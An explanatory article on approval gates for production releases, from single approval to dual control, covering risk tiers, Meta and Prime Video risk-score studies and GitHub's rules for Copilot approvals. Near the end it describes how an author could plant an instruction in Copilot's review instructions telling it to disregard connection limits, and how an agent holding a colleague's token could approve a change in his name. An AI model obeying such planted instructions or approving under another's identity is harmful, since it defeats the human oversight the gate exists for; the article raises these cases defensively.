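# Approval gates for releasing changes to production, from single approval to dual control

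## What is a promotion gate, and how does dual control differ from single approval?

A promotion gate is a condition that a software change must meet before it is *promoted*, or moved from one environment to the next. The final environment is *production*, the live system that real users depend on. Some organisations have no gate, some rely on automated tests, and others require an authorised person to approve the change. Under *dual control*, two authorised parties must each act, and neither can release the change alone.

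A *production incident* is a failure of the live system that the organisation records. A gate should make incidents rarer, but it delays every change, including harmless ones. Most of what outsiders know about how well gates work comes from software companies and AI laboratories reporting on themselves.

### One change on its way to production

Suppose an online shop's payment service asks a bank to authorise each card payment and gives up if no answer comes within two seconds. Payments fail for customers of slow banks, so an engineer wants to raise this limit, the *timeout*, to ten seconds. The edit changes a single number and takes a minute, but it is riskier than it looks because the service holds a connection open while it waits. If one bank stalls completely at a busy hour, ten-second waits can use up every connection and stop payments for everybody, including customers whose banks are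 working.

O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Building and Delivering* describes the usual route from writing and compiling code, through testing, to a repository or staging environment and then to production. The change's author edits the file on her own machine and runs whatever tests she likes. She then opens a *pull request* (at Meta, a *diff*), a proposed change that colleagues can read before it enters the shared code. Tests run automatically, and an *automated reviewer*, usually a language model, may also read the change and comment on it. Once the change has met the required conditions, somebody *merges* it (at Meta, *lands* it) into the main body of code. That code goes to *staging*, a rehearsal copy of the system with no real customers, and then to production.

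A gate can stand at the merge, at the entry to staging or at the last step into production. Gates on access and configuration are easier to overlook. Google's published guidance on security and reliability recommends peer review for access requests and configuration changes as well as for code. An engineer who can log in to the payment server and enter a new timeout there can bypass the merge gate. A timeout is also often a configuration setting, and settings may be distributed separately from code. Google gives the example of a list of blocked internet addresses, which has to reach the servers faster than anyone would want to rebuild and restart the server program, so an organisation may end up with two distribution systems. If only the system for code has a gate, a change to the timeout can reach production without passing through one.

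In a *gradual rollout*, the team releases the change to a small share of users or machines first and widens the release if nothing breaks. If something breaks, the team can *revert* the change, which means undoing it after the merge, in this example by restoring the two-second timeout. Both techniques limit the damage from a wrong decision at the gate, but the gate is still needed. The ten-second timeout does no damage until a bank stalls, which may happen weeks after the rollout has reached every server. A revert restores the old timeout but does not recover lost sales or undo any copying of customer data in the meantime.

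### Four levels of gate

The levels differ in who can put the new timeout into production without anybody else's help.

| Level | What the gate demands | Who can release the change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open promotion, no tests | Nothing | The author |
| Open promotion, automated tests only | The tests pass | The author, once the tests pass |
| Single approval | One authorised person agrees | That person, who may also be the author |
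| Dual control | Two authorised parties each act | Nobody |

A release process that relies only on automated tests still counts as open promotion, because nobody has to approve the change. Tests catch only the problems their writers anticipated. For example, a test suite with a simulated bank that responds instantly would pass whether the timeout was two seconds or ten. In many set-ups, the author can also edit the tests in the same pull request as the code.

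Single approval adds a named person who is responsible for the release. That might be a release manager who can send any version to production, including her own work, or a senior engineer who can approve her own pull requests. The gate restricts people without that authority, such as a contractor or a new recruit, but not the approver.

Dual control requires two parties to approve a change before it is released. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term *dual authorization*, or two-person control, for a mechanism that will not execute an action until two authorised individuals have approved it. "Parties" is broader than "individuals" because it can include an *automated approver*, an automated reviewer whose approval counts at the gate, although written standards may insist on a human. An organisation can also run several levels of approval side by side and use a *risk score*, a model's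 estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident relative to other changes, to decide which level each change needs.

### Counting people instead of approvals

Code-hosting services let a team set how many approvals a pull request needs. This number is a poor guide to the level of the gate because it doesn't count the author, who has already acted before the first approval.

A gate set to require one approval is dual control if the approver must be someone other than the author, because two people then take part in the release. If the author may approve her own change, one person is in control. If the gate requires two approvals and excludes the author, three people take part. So a team that goes from one outside approval to two may think it is moving from single approval to dual control, but it already had dual control and is moving from two people to three. The phrase "second approver"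 is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean the second person to look at a change or the third, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

SLSA's *Source*, part of a public specification for securing the software supply chain, counts trusted persons, meaning humans whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. At its highest level, two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer or, if the author is from outside, two reviewers. If a volunteer submits a change and one team member approves it, only one trusted person has agreed, and that team member might even be the volunteer using a second account. SLSA lists this use of two accounts as a threat, and its remedy is to count trusted persons rather than accounts.

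Both people also have to agree to the same change. Suppose a colleague approves a value of ten seconds and the author then edits the pull request to a hundred. If the old approval still counts, the author has released the new value alone. Under SLSA, approval therefore applies to the final revision, and anything the author adds along the way also needs review. Each approval covers only one branch, so content approved for one branch needs a new review before it enters another, except in routine automatic merges such as cutting a release.

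The gate also depends on who can change its configuration. An author who cannot release the timeout alone may still be able to switch off the rule that stops her, or give herself the power to switch it off. Under SLSA, if changes enter the branch while the rule is off, the organisation can claim the protection only from a later starting point.

*Separation of duties* is the rule that whoever makes a change may not authorise it. It overlaps with dual control but is not the same. If a gate requires two approvals and accepts the author's as one of them, it is dual control because two people are involved, but the author is authorising her own work. When one team member approves a volunteer's change, the duties are separated, but there is no dual control because only one authorised party has acted. The rule applies to each change separately, so an engineer may write one change and approve a colleague's,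 much as a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques against others, but never against his own.

### Mistakes and insiders

Google, which calls the practice *multi-party authorization*, gives several reasons for requiring a second person. A second person can prevent mistakes. The requirement also discourages sabotage and makes it harder, because an attacker has to compromise another employee or write a harmful change that passes review. The record of who approved what helps investigators later, and the requirement may reassure customers that nobody can change the service alone. These last two benefits are by-products of the main purposes, preventing mistakes and guarding against sabotage, which require different things of the approver.

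Catching a mistake takes competence. The reviewer of the timeout has to know that a waiting request holds a connection, and has to consider what happens when a bank stalls. NIST's control for system changes, in the copy at myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, calls for two qualified people who can judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and holds both accountable. For catching mistakes, who the reviewers are matters less than their skill. The author might find the problem herself when she rereads her work the next morning, and a test that simulated a stalled bank would reveal it too.

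Stopping an insider takes a second person, however expert the insider is. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes how the company controls what runs in its production systems, treats three cases alike: an employee with malicious intent, an employee whose account an attacker has taken over, and an employee who received access by accident. In each case, the protection comes from requiring more than one identity. An accountant with his own account would meet that requirement without understanding the payment code. He would miss the timeout problem, but a thief with the engineer's password would still need his approval. The thief could easily get it by writing a plausible description, so the second person must also understand the code to stop an attacker who disguises the change.

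Even when two different people must approve a change, one attacker may be able to give both approvals. Google warns that approvers in large organisations all use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. It recommends having the user confirm risky requests on a separate, hardened phone. The phone alone does not protect against insiders, since the same person holds both devices, so Google recommends combining it with approval by a colleague. Google calls the combination a very strong defence that puts little burden on the organisation, but it is judging its own method and gives no measurements.

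Two people can also conspire. NIST presents separation of duties only as a way to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", in the text reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating dual authorization duties, which makes it harder for a dishonest pair to rely on each other.

A more common failure is that an engineer doesn't feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from a colleague standing at her desk. Google considers an approval system to have little value if nobody can say no, and proposes letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterwards or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. When software gives the first opinion, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated judgement without checking it, can also lead people to approve a request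 without proper review, even if nobody pressures them.

The second person may also be asleep. If the new timeout has stopped all payments at three in the morning, reverting it also needs approval, and the business loses sales while someone looks for an approver. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Google's guidance avoids some of the delay but keeps the second person. During an incident, an engineer can act on production directly, without code review, with a colleague's approval.

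### Where two-person control came from

The best-known version of dual control guards nuclear weapons. When a launch order reaches a crew of the American Minuteman missile, both operators compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each operator can open only one. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another launch centre has to do the same. US Air Force policy requires each operator to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something incorrect or unauthorised, which covers both purposes of having a second person. The crew checks that the order is genuine but has no step for judging whether it is wise. That kind of judgement is much of what a reviewer of the timeout has to supply.

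Banks use a similar rule, called *maker-checker* or the four-eyes principle, in which one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it. Accountants generalised the idea into separation of duties, which assigns authorising a payment, holding the asset, recording the transaction and reconciling the books to different people, so that no one person can both commit a fraud and hide it.

In 1973 the computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that locks with two keys could be useful in computer systems. Different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) brought the accounting tradition into computer security. David Clark worked at MIT and David Wilson at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They observed that most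 discussion of computer security, led by the US Department of Defense, was about keeping secrets, whereas a business that uses computers to control its assets worries first about whether its data are correct. Their model lets users alter important data only through approved procedures, and it bars whoever certifies a procedure from carrying it out. In October 1987, four professional and government bodies sponsored a workshop in response, to lay the ground for a common model of integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

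## How is the gate matched to the risk of a change?

A company that required dual control for every change would need a second person to approve spelling corrections as well as changes to payment timeouts. In *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns teams running AI agents that heavy approval processes slow routine work and that people bypass them in emergencies, while too little approval can lead to unforeseen incidents. One compromise is to sort changes into risk tiers, using fixed rules or a risk score, and give each tier its own gate.

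### Tiers set by rule

The AWS scheme covers changes to an agent's prompt (its written instructions), model, tools and guardrails.

| Tier | Typical changes | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Minor rewording of a prompt, logging settings | Automated validation only |
| Medium risk | A new tool, a restructured prompt, different model parameters | Automated validation and peer review |
| High risk | More autonomy, a new category of tools, a different model, altered guardrails | Automated validation and approval by several stakeholders, including a technical lead and a business owner |

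AWS recommends open promotion with automated tests for low-risk changes and dual control for medium-risk ones. High-risk changes involve at least three people, unless the lead or the owner wrote the change. Automated validation runs first, so reviewers don't spend time on changes that fail it. If an approver doesn't respond, a backup approver takes over the riskier changes, and low-risk ones may go through automatically. Automatic approval keeps work moving, but it turns a gate into open promotion whenever the approver is unavailable. AWS presents the scheme as good practice and gives no measurements of its effect.

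GitLab's *Change Management Policy* bases the tier on the system that a change touches. GitLab, which makes a platform for hosting and releasing code, applies the policy to systems it ranks as mission critical, business critical or business operational. It exempts administrative systems but encourages staff to follow the policy there too. The tier determines only whether the policy applies, not how many people must approve a change. Every system in scope requires separation of duties, and if a reviewer edits a change, someone else must review the edit. Emergency changes typically go ahead first and get approval afterwards.

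The two schemes would treat the ten-second timeout differently. A scheme like GitLab's would require a reviewer because a payment service is critical, however small the edit. A scheme like AWS's would put an edit in the lowest tier only if it cannot materially alter behaviour, so someone has to recognise that changing a single number can materially alter it.

Organisations often set tiers by five features of a change: how many users it affects, whether the team can reverse it, and whether it involves sensitive data, money or permissions. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, blocks all changes around big live broadcasts, when one fault could reach millions of viewers. At Meta, a change's author can clear a high-risk warning by adding a plan for safe rollback, such as a switch that turns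 the new code off, according to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues). GitLab suggests security testing where a change involves sensitive data, and its policy covers new access rights and roles as well as code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta keeps code under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, out of RADAR, its system for approving some changes without a human.

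These features mostly describe how much damage a fault would do. They say much less about how likely a fault is.

### Tiers set by prediction

Meta first used its risk score, the *Diff Risk Score*, to relax *code freezes*, periods when engineers may not merge changes. The company freezes code when an outage would do the most harm, such as around Black Friday, and when few engineers are available to fix one, such as on weekends.

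Meta's earliest code freezes stopped all changes, and engineers objected that many of their changes could not affect users. Meta then asked an expert in each area to list the folders where changes seemed riskiest. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested those lists against past changes. The lists would have held back 27.3% of all changes and caught about 38% of those that caused incidents, only modestly better than the 27.3% expected from holding back changes at random. With the same share held back, a model that scored files would have caught 56%, and a model that scored whole changes would have caught 60.8%.

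Both models use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features include the size of the change, the number of files, the complexity of the code, the author's experience with that code and whether the code belongs to a critical service. The strongest predictor was whether an earlier change to the same files had caused an incident.

A regression of this kind doesn't take into account what the new code does, so it may flag a change that only adds comments because the file has a bad history. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, therefore trained language models on the title, the test plan and the code itself. The training set held 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. They trained each model to output 1 for a harmful change and 0 for a harmless one, and used the probability of a 1 as the risk score.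 They then tested the models on about 181,000 later changes, of which 305 had caused incidents. When they flagged the riskiest 10%, the best language model caught 42.3% of the harmful changes and the regression caught 27.9%. The language model caught 39.4% in a second part of Meta, whose code was not in its training data.

Adams and colleagues give a higher figure. They say the score is tuned to catch as many harmful changes as possible for a given share of changes flagged, "for example, flagging 10% of diffs while catching 60%" of the harmful ones. They present no test data for that figure, so it is best read as an illustration. They also explain that Meta's P5 threshold means only the safest 5% of changes qualify for lighter treatment, while P20 means the safest 20% and P50 the safest half.

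*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly two in a thousand of the changes it studied were harmful. At that rate, 10,000 changes would include about 20 harmful ones. If the model flags 1,000 changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones, the flagged group holds 12 and the other 9,000 changes hold 8. The chance of harm is then 1.2% in the flagged group and 0.09% outside it, so a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to be harmful. If the model catches 42.3% of the harmful changes, as in the published test, a flagged change is between six and seven times as likely to be harmful.

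Even so, 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless, and reviewers need to know where to look. Liu and colleagues therefore highlighted the passages to which the language model gave most weight. They checked the highlights against real outages for which experts had marked the faulty lines. The two top-ranked blocks of code contained a faulty line in 53.85% of cases and made up about a quarter of the changed lines. Several of the reported percentages fit a total of 26 cases, so the test set may have been very small. Of 55 comments from engineers who tried the tool, 48 were negative. Some complained that it highlighted test files or boilerplate. The tool could also highlight passages that had lowered the model's estimate of the risk.

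Meta used the score on live decisions during its freezes. Over three days of record traffic in July 2023, the file model held back 26% of changes. The engineers who wrote the changes released a third of those themselves by choosing from a list of accepted reasons, and Mockus and colleagues report no major incidents. In that winter's freeze, the model for whole changes held back 16%. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, yet incidents fell by 52%, so incidents per merged change fell by about two-thirds. The study had no control group, and much besides the model may have differed between the two winters. It is good evidence that Meta could loosen its freezes without an obvious rise in incidents, but weaker evidence that the model caused the fall. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) adds that during one event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000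 changes that a full freeze would have blocked. It also reports 19 uses of Meta's risk tools.

### The Prime Video study

Prime Video wants to replace its own freezes with something similar that does not need data about individual developers, which raise privacy concerns, or a long project history, which new projects lack. Kurup and colleagues used the reports that Amazon engineers must write after an incident to trace 149 harmful changes, and added 2,831 changes that had caused no incident. For each change they recorded 28 features, covering the structure and complexity of the code, the size of the edit, its purpose and any breaches of coding style. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, extracted most of these features, and a conventional classifier built from decision trees predicted whether the change was harmful.

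The best classifier had a *precision* of 0.926, meaning 92.6% of the changes it flagged were harmful, and a *recall* of 0.788, meaning it flagged 78.8% of the harmful changes. On a public collection of open-source changes, precision fell to 0.689 and recall rose to 0.875. When the researchers asked a newer language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the Prime Video changes directly, it found about as many of the harmful ones as the best classifier but raised more than five false alarms for each one it found.

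Precision depends on how common harmful changes are in the test set, because false alarms come from harmless changes and correct alarms from harmful ones. A study can therefore inflate precision by testing on too many harmful changes. This study avoided that, since 149 of its 2,980 test changes (5%) were harmful, which matches the roughly 5% of Prime Video's production changes that lead to reported incidents. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 0.33% of harmless changes. With the same error rates, precision would exceed 99% if half the test set were harmful. If two changes per thousand were harmful, as at Meta, it would be about 32%.

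The base rate also affects what "low risk" means. At Prime Video, about 1.1% of the changes that the classifier cleared would still cause incidents, which is close to the 1.2% among the *flagged* changes in the Meta example. The two companies define incidents differently, so the comparison is rough, but a threshold copied from one to the other could be badly wrong.

Results may also be worse in live use. Kurup and colleagues used cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves in turn as the test set for a model trained on the rest. They did not split the data by date, so the model could learn from later changes when judging earlier ones. The 149 harmful changes came from only 100 code reviews, so closely related changes may have ended up in both the training and test sets. The researchers next plan to run the model silently during live events. They intend it to flag changes for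 human review, with engineers making the decision.

### When a second approval pays

A risk score ranks changes but does not say where to put the cut-off. That depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a change still contains a harmful fault after the first approval
- *c*, the share of such faults that the second approver catches
- *L*, the loss if the fault reaches production
- *k*, the cost of the second review, including the delay

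Suppose a change with one approval has probability p of causing a failure, and that failure would cost the organisation L. A second approval costs k and has probability c of catching the fault before release. It reduces the expected loss from p × L to p × (1 − c) × L, so it is worth having when p × c × L exceeds k, or equivalently when p exceeds k / (c × L).

In an invented example, the second approver catches a quarter of the remaining faults, an incident costs $100,000 and the review costs $100. The review then breaks even at p = 100 / (0.25 × 100,000), or 0.4%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and assumes they are ranked as accurately as the best model from Abreu and colleagues ranked its test set. Meta's incident rate can roughly stand in for p because its engineers review changes before merging them.

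| Position in the ranking | Changes | Harmful changes | Chance of harm | Expected saving per second approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 500 | 5.2 | 1.05% | $262 |
| Next 5% | 500 | 3.2 | 0.64% | $161 |
| Next 40% | 4,000 | 9.2 | 0.23% | $58 |
| Safest 50% | 5,000 | 2.3 | 0.05% | $12 |

At $100 each, second approvals save more than they cost for the riskiest tenth of changes, but on average lose money on the rest. Requiring them for all 10,000 changes would cost $1 million and prevent five incidents, saving $500,000. Requiring them for only the riskiest 1,000 would cost $100,000 and prevent about two incidents, saving a little over $200,000.

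The break-even probability depends heavily on L, the cost of an incident. If L is $10 million, break-even falls to 0.004% and even the safest half of the changes should get a second approval. If L is $1,000, break-even is 40% and almost none of them should. The Diff Risk Score mainly estimates p, the probability of an incident, while rules about money, data and critical systems mostly reflect L. An organisation that uses only the score will therefore under-protect its payment system, but using only the rules will send many harmless changes to a second approver.

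The cost k may be small. Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta. For about half of them, Meta automatically assigned an extra reviewer and asked the change's author for a reason if they tried to merge without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer. The time from publishing a change to closing it rose by 0.45%, and reviewers wrote 6% more comments. But authors could override the request, so a compulsory second approval would probably cause more delay. The trial did not measure incidents, so it provides no estimate of c, which is much harder to determine.

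### Changes that end up in the wrong tier

An approval tier based on the size of a change will miss small edits that can have large effects. The evidence on size as a predictor of risk is mixed. The number of lines changed was among the stronger predictors in Meta's regression. At Prime Video, a classifier that used only the size of the edit did far worse than one that used only the structure and complexity of the code, and dropping the size features from the full model made almost no difference. Complexity would also miss a changed timeout in a short, simple file. A model that analyzes the text has a better chance of catching it, if the change goes through the code system. Meta names configuration changes as another large cause of incidents and is still developing separate models for them.

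Rare catastrophes are even harder to predict, because models are trained on past incidents. Meta's training labels are also the same for every incident, regardless of severity, so a model that catches 60% of incidents could miss the worst one and score just as well. A change that caused an undiscovered data leak is labeled harmless. New systems have no history of incidents, and the regression in Mockus and colleagues gives a lower risk score to changes that touch only recently created files.

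Even a very large data set cannot rule out a rare catastrophe. If one never occurred in 855,282 changes, the usual statistical bound still allows a rate of up to about one in 285,000. With the c and k used above, a second approval on every change could be worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than about $114 million. For losses that large, assigning changes to a tier by a fixed rule is safer than relying on a risk score. AWS's scheme, for example, puts every change to an agent's guardrails in the top tier, whether or not such a change has ever caused trouble.

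Authors can also change their work to avoid the stricter gate. An engineer might raise the timeout by one second in each of eight separate changes, or add a dangerous feature in one change and switch it on in another. This is hard to distinguish from good practice, since smaller changes are easier to review. For large changes, the warning screen that Liu and colleagues reproduce recommends "incremental smaller changes" and a second reviewer. In the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, 9.56% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold when the extra reviewer was involved, which the researchers count as a success. They note that authors often rework a change to get under the threshold, which also spares them the extra review. Some of that rework surely makes the code safer, but a lower score cannot show how much, because the authors were trying to lower it.

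Splitting a change into smaller ones is less likely to avoid a stricter gate when tiers are based on the system being changed than when they are based on the size or kind of change. Each of the eight timeout edits touches the payment service and so needs a reviewer, but a reviewer who sees them one at a time may still approve them all. In AWS's scheme, a team could add tools one by one at medium risk until the agent had as much freedom as a high-risk change would give it. To catch this, someone has to periodically compare the system with the last version that passed the stricter gate and review the accumulated difference as a single change.

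## Who counts as an approver, and may a machine be one?

A risk tier has an effect only if software blocks the release of a change until the right people have approved it. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, administrators do this by combining several settings, many of which exist because simpler ones could be bypassed.

### From pull request to production

The new timeout has to go into the *main branch*, the version of the code the shop builds its releases from. An administrator can protect this branch so that every change has to arrive as a pull request. *Branch protection rules*, the written policy of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), requires at least one approval and passing tests before a merge. It also forbids deleting the branch, overwriting its history or bypassing the pull request.

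According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, an approval counts only if it comes from someone who has write or admin permission for the repository and is not the pull request's author. Approvals from people without that permission appear in a separate list and do not affect the merge. If someone with write access requests changes, the pull request normally cannot be merged until that person approves it.

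Someone with write access may not understand payments, so a team can also list *code owners*, the people responsible for particular files. Phalanx's *GitHub CODEOWNERS* describes a repository at the Rubin Observatory where changes to owned files need an owner's approval and changes to other files need none. The repository therefore uses dual control for some files and open promotion for others. The list of owners also needs an owner, because otherwise an engineer could merge a change that removes the payment team from the list and then raise the timeout alone.

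In November 2025 GitHub added a stricter version, which lets an organisation require a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen files across all its repositories (*Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets*, 2025). GitHub's example requires two approvals from one team for files in a format that often holds settings, where a timeout may well be set.

A team can keep approvals tied to the final revision by having GitHub cancel them whenever the code changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, warns that an attacker could add harmful code just before the merge. Cancelling old approvals still leaves a gap, because a colleague could push his own edit to the pull request and then approve the result. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that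 prevents this by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push. On its own, this setting is weaker than cancelling old approvals, because at a gate with two required approvals, an old approval could still count beside one new one. GitHub considers cancelling old approvals safer for teams worried about people slipping unapproved code into an approved pull request.

GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes another gate, between the merged code and the live system. A team can name up to six people or groups who may approve a release to production, but only one of them has to. A longer list makes an approver easier to find without adding a second approval. The release job gets the passwords stored for production only after GitHub has recorded the approval, but an engineer who has her own copy of those passwords can release without running the job. A team can also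 bar people from approving deployments they started. However, the author of a change can still approve its release if she is on the list of reviewers and a colleague started the deployment.

Reviewers read source code, but servers run a package built from it. Kosli's *Deployment Approvals*, a control written by a company that sells compliance software, therefore requires a link between each approval and the exact package that goes live. The link can be a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the package changes. The build system stores the hash with the approval, and the deployment system computes it again and rejects a package that doesn't match. This catches a package swapped after approval but misses harmful code that a compromised build machine inserted before computing the hash, so the build machine also needs protection.

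### Emergency overrides

Administrators can usually get past these settings. On GitHub, repository owners and administrators can merge a pull request that has no approval. GitHub also has an option to bypass the deployment rules and force all waiting jobs through, unless the team has disabled it for the environment. With such exceptions, dual control applies to most engineers but not to the few who can bypass the gate. UKHSA's policy forbids bypassing pull requests, which protects the branch better but may delay an urgent fix, for example when payments stop working overnight.

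Google keeps a second person involved even then, while GitLab allows approval afterwards, which is too late to prevent the damage. Later review can still discourage abuse and catch a hasty repair before it causes a second failure, but only if the reviewer learns of the override automatically, because a dishonest engineer would not report it.

In the later review, somebody has to decide whether the emergency justified the override, and somebody has to read the code as if it were still an open pull request, with the power to have it reverted. A team that reviews only the override may approve it because the outage was real, and leave an untested repair in production for months. Counting overrides also helps. If engineers use an exception for a third of the held changes, as in Meta's July 2023 freeze, it is part of the normal process and the organisation should judge it as such.

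Organisations can reduce the need for overrides by having a separate rule for restoring the previous version. Two people have already approved the two-second timeout, so letting one on-call engineer restore it is much less risky than letting her release new code alone. An attacker with her password could still restore an old version with a known security hole, but limiting the exception to the last few versions would reduce that risk.

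### How GitHub's rules came to cover Copilot

GitHub closed several gaps in its approval rules in 2023. Before June, pull requests could combine approvals, and a change could reach a protected branch without an approved pull request, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023). In October, GitHub banned listed reviewers from approving deployments they had started, according to its *Actions* (2023).

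Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, created a similar gap when it began to write changes. Because Copilot opens the pull request, a rule that bars only the author from approving would let an engineer ask for a change and then approve it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the engineer's approval does not count toward the required number and that another reviewer must approve.

By default, a person must also give permission before Copilot's changes start *workflows*, automated jobs that run tests and may have access to passwords. Administrators can drop that step, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub acknowledges the security risk but says waiting for approval slows down testing.

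Copilot also reviews code, and until recently its reviews were only advice. On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators make Copilot's approval count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* distinguishes this approval from the assessment now included in every Copilot review, which gives a verdict on the pull request but doesn't affect the merge. Copilot approval is off by default. An enterprise can keep it off everywhere or let its organisations decide, and they can in turn leave the decision to individual repositories. Repository administrators can also limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel the approval, and Copilot then has to review the change again.

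In late October 2026, GitHub still described Copilot approvals as a public preview, so it may still change how they work. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), an update from mid-November, adds several other features but does not move approvals out of preview. Approvals were therefore probably still in preview at the start of December.

Some of Copilot's design choices matter little while its reviews are advice, but become weaknesses once its approval lets a change through the gate. For example, Copilot skips dependency files, which list the outside software a program uses. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, points out that attackers use these files to bring in harmful packages with familiar-looking names. He could not tell from the documentation whether Copilot would approve a pull request that changes only these files, and suggests trying it in a test repository.

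Copilot also takes a repository's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a convenience, since authors can try new instructions before merging them. But the author of the timeout change could add an instruction to disregard connection limits, and Copilot would apply it when reviewing her change. A team can reduce this risk by making a person the code owner of the instruction files, so nobody can alter them without human approval.

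GitHub tells users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review. Cornelißen sees no real contradiction in this, arguing that GitHub supplies the tool and deliberately leaves the responsibility with the customer.

### One request, one vendor

Suppose an engineer asks Copilot's coding agent to raise the timeout. The agent opens a pull request, and Copilot's reviewer approves it. The table shows how many people must take part and how many independent parties must check the code. A party counts as independent if it neither asked for the change nor comes from the same vendor as the agent that wrote it.

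| Setting | People who must act | Independent parties that must check the code |
|---|---|---|
| One approval required, Copilot's does not count (default) | 2: the engineer and a colleague | 1: the colleague |
| One approval required, Copilot's counts | 1: the engineer | 0 |
| Two approvals required, Copilot's counts as one | 2: the engineer and a colleague | 1: the colleague |
| One approval required, Copilot may not approve payment files | 2: the engineer and a colleague | 1: the colleague |
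| One approval required, another vendor's automated approver counts | 1: the engineer | 1: the other vendor's approver |

The second and third rows assume that Copilot's approval counts even when Copilot wrote the change. GitHub has extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own agent. Its documentation says a Copilot approval can satisfy the approval rule as a teammate's would, but doesn't say whether this includes changes Copilot wrote. An administrator should test this before relying on either answer.

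The zero in the second row is a strict count, because one vendor's product can use several companies' models. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that Copilot's reviews can combine models from different providers, so the agent and the reviewer may run on different models. But customers cannot choose the reviewer's models, so a team cannot guarantee that they differ from the agent's. Even if they did, GitHub would still control how both products work.

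Some teams, including those under UKHSA's policy, block a merge until somebody has resolved every review comment. Copilot now marks its own comments as resolved when a new commit addresses them, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). If the engineer has Copilot's agent write that commit, the same product has written the comment, made the fix and checked that the fix is adequate, and the engineer may never have opened the file.

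The number of people who have to act can fall to zero if a scheduled job triggers the change and the pull request merges automatically. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes a rival product that can take a change from pull request to merge without human involvement, under a policy the team has written.

Every count in the table depends on GitHub correctly identifying who is acting. Charlie Labs, whose product is a coding agent, warns that GitHub cannot distinguish an agent that uses a person's account from that person. If the engineer's agent has her colleague's access token, it can approve the change in his name. GitHub's records would then show two people when only one took part. Charlie Labs advises allowing only humans on the team that gives required approvals and not letting agents bypass the rules.

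The second row is also hard to place among the four levels of gate. If Copilot's reviewer counts as an authorised party, the gate is dual control, because the engineer cannot release the timeout change without its approval. If the reviewer is an automated test, the gate is open promotion, because she can release the change alone once the test passes. Her ability to edit the reviewer's instructions favours the second description, and the reviewer would more plausibly count as a party if she could not edit them.

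### What written rules require

The wording of an outside rule may determine who or what can approve a particular company's changes. UKHSA's branch rules require "at least one approval", which an automated approval would satisfy on that wording alone. Kosli's control requires approval by at least one *person* other than the author, who must understand the nature and scope of the change. It recommends more than one approver for highly sensitive systems.

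NIST's dual authorization control for system changes calls for two qualified people, both of whom are held accountable. A language model might pass a test of skill, but an organisation cannot discipline it or ask it to answer for a decision a year later. Read literally, the control would allow a Copilot approval only in addition to those of two people.

NIST's separation-of-duties control is more open to interpretation. Kosli reads it as requiring that the approver not be the person who made the change. This reading rules out self-approval but doesn't settle whether software may approve. It also leaves unclear who made the change when an engineer requested it and an agent wrote it. GitHub avoids that problem by barring the requester from approving.

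SLSA has the clearest rule. Only humans can be trusted persons, so an automated approver does not count towards the total at SLSA's highest level. A strict reading may even rule out GitHub's default arrangement, because Copilot uploaded the change and the colleague who approved it is the only trusted person among the uploader and reviewers. An organisation could argue that the engineer is the real uploader, since she asked for the change and GitHub associates a human co-author with the agent's pull requests. It is safer to have two other people approve the change, because GitHub would not count the engineer's approval.

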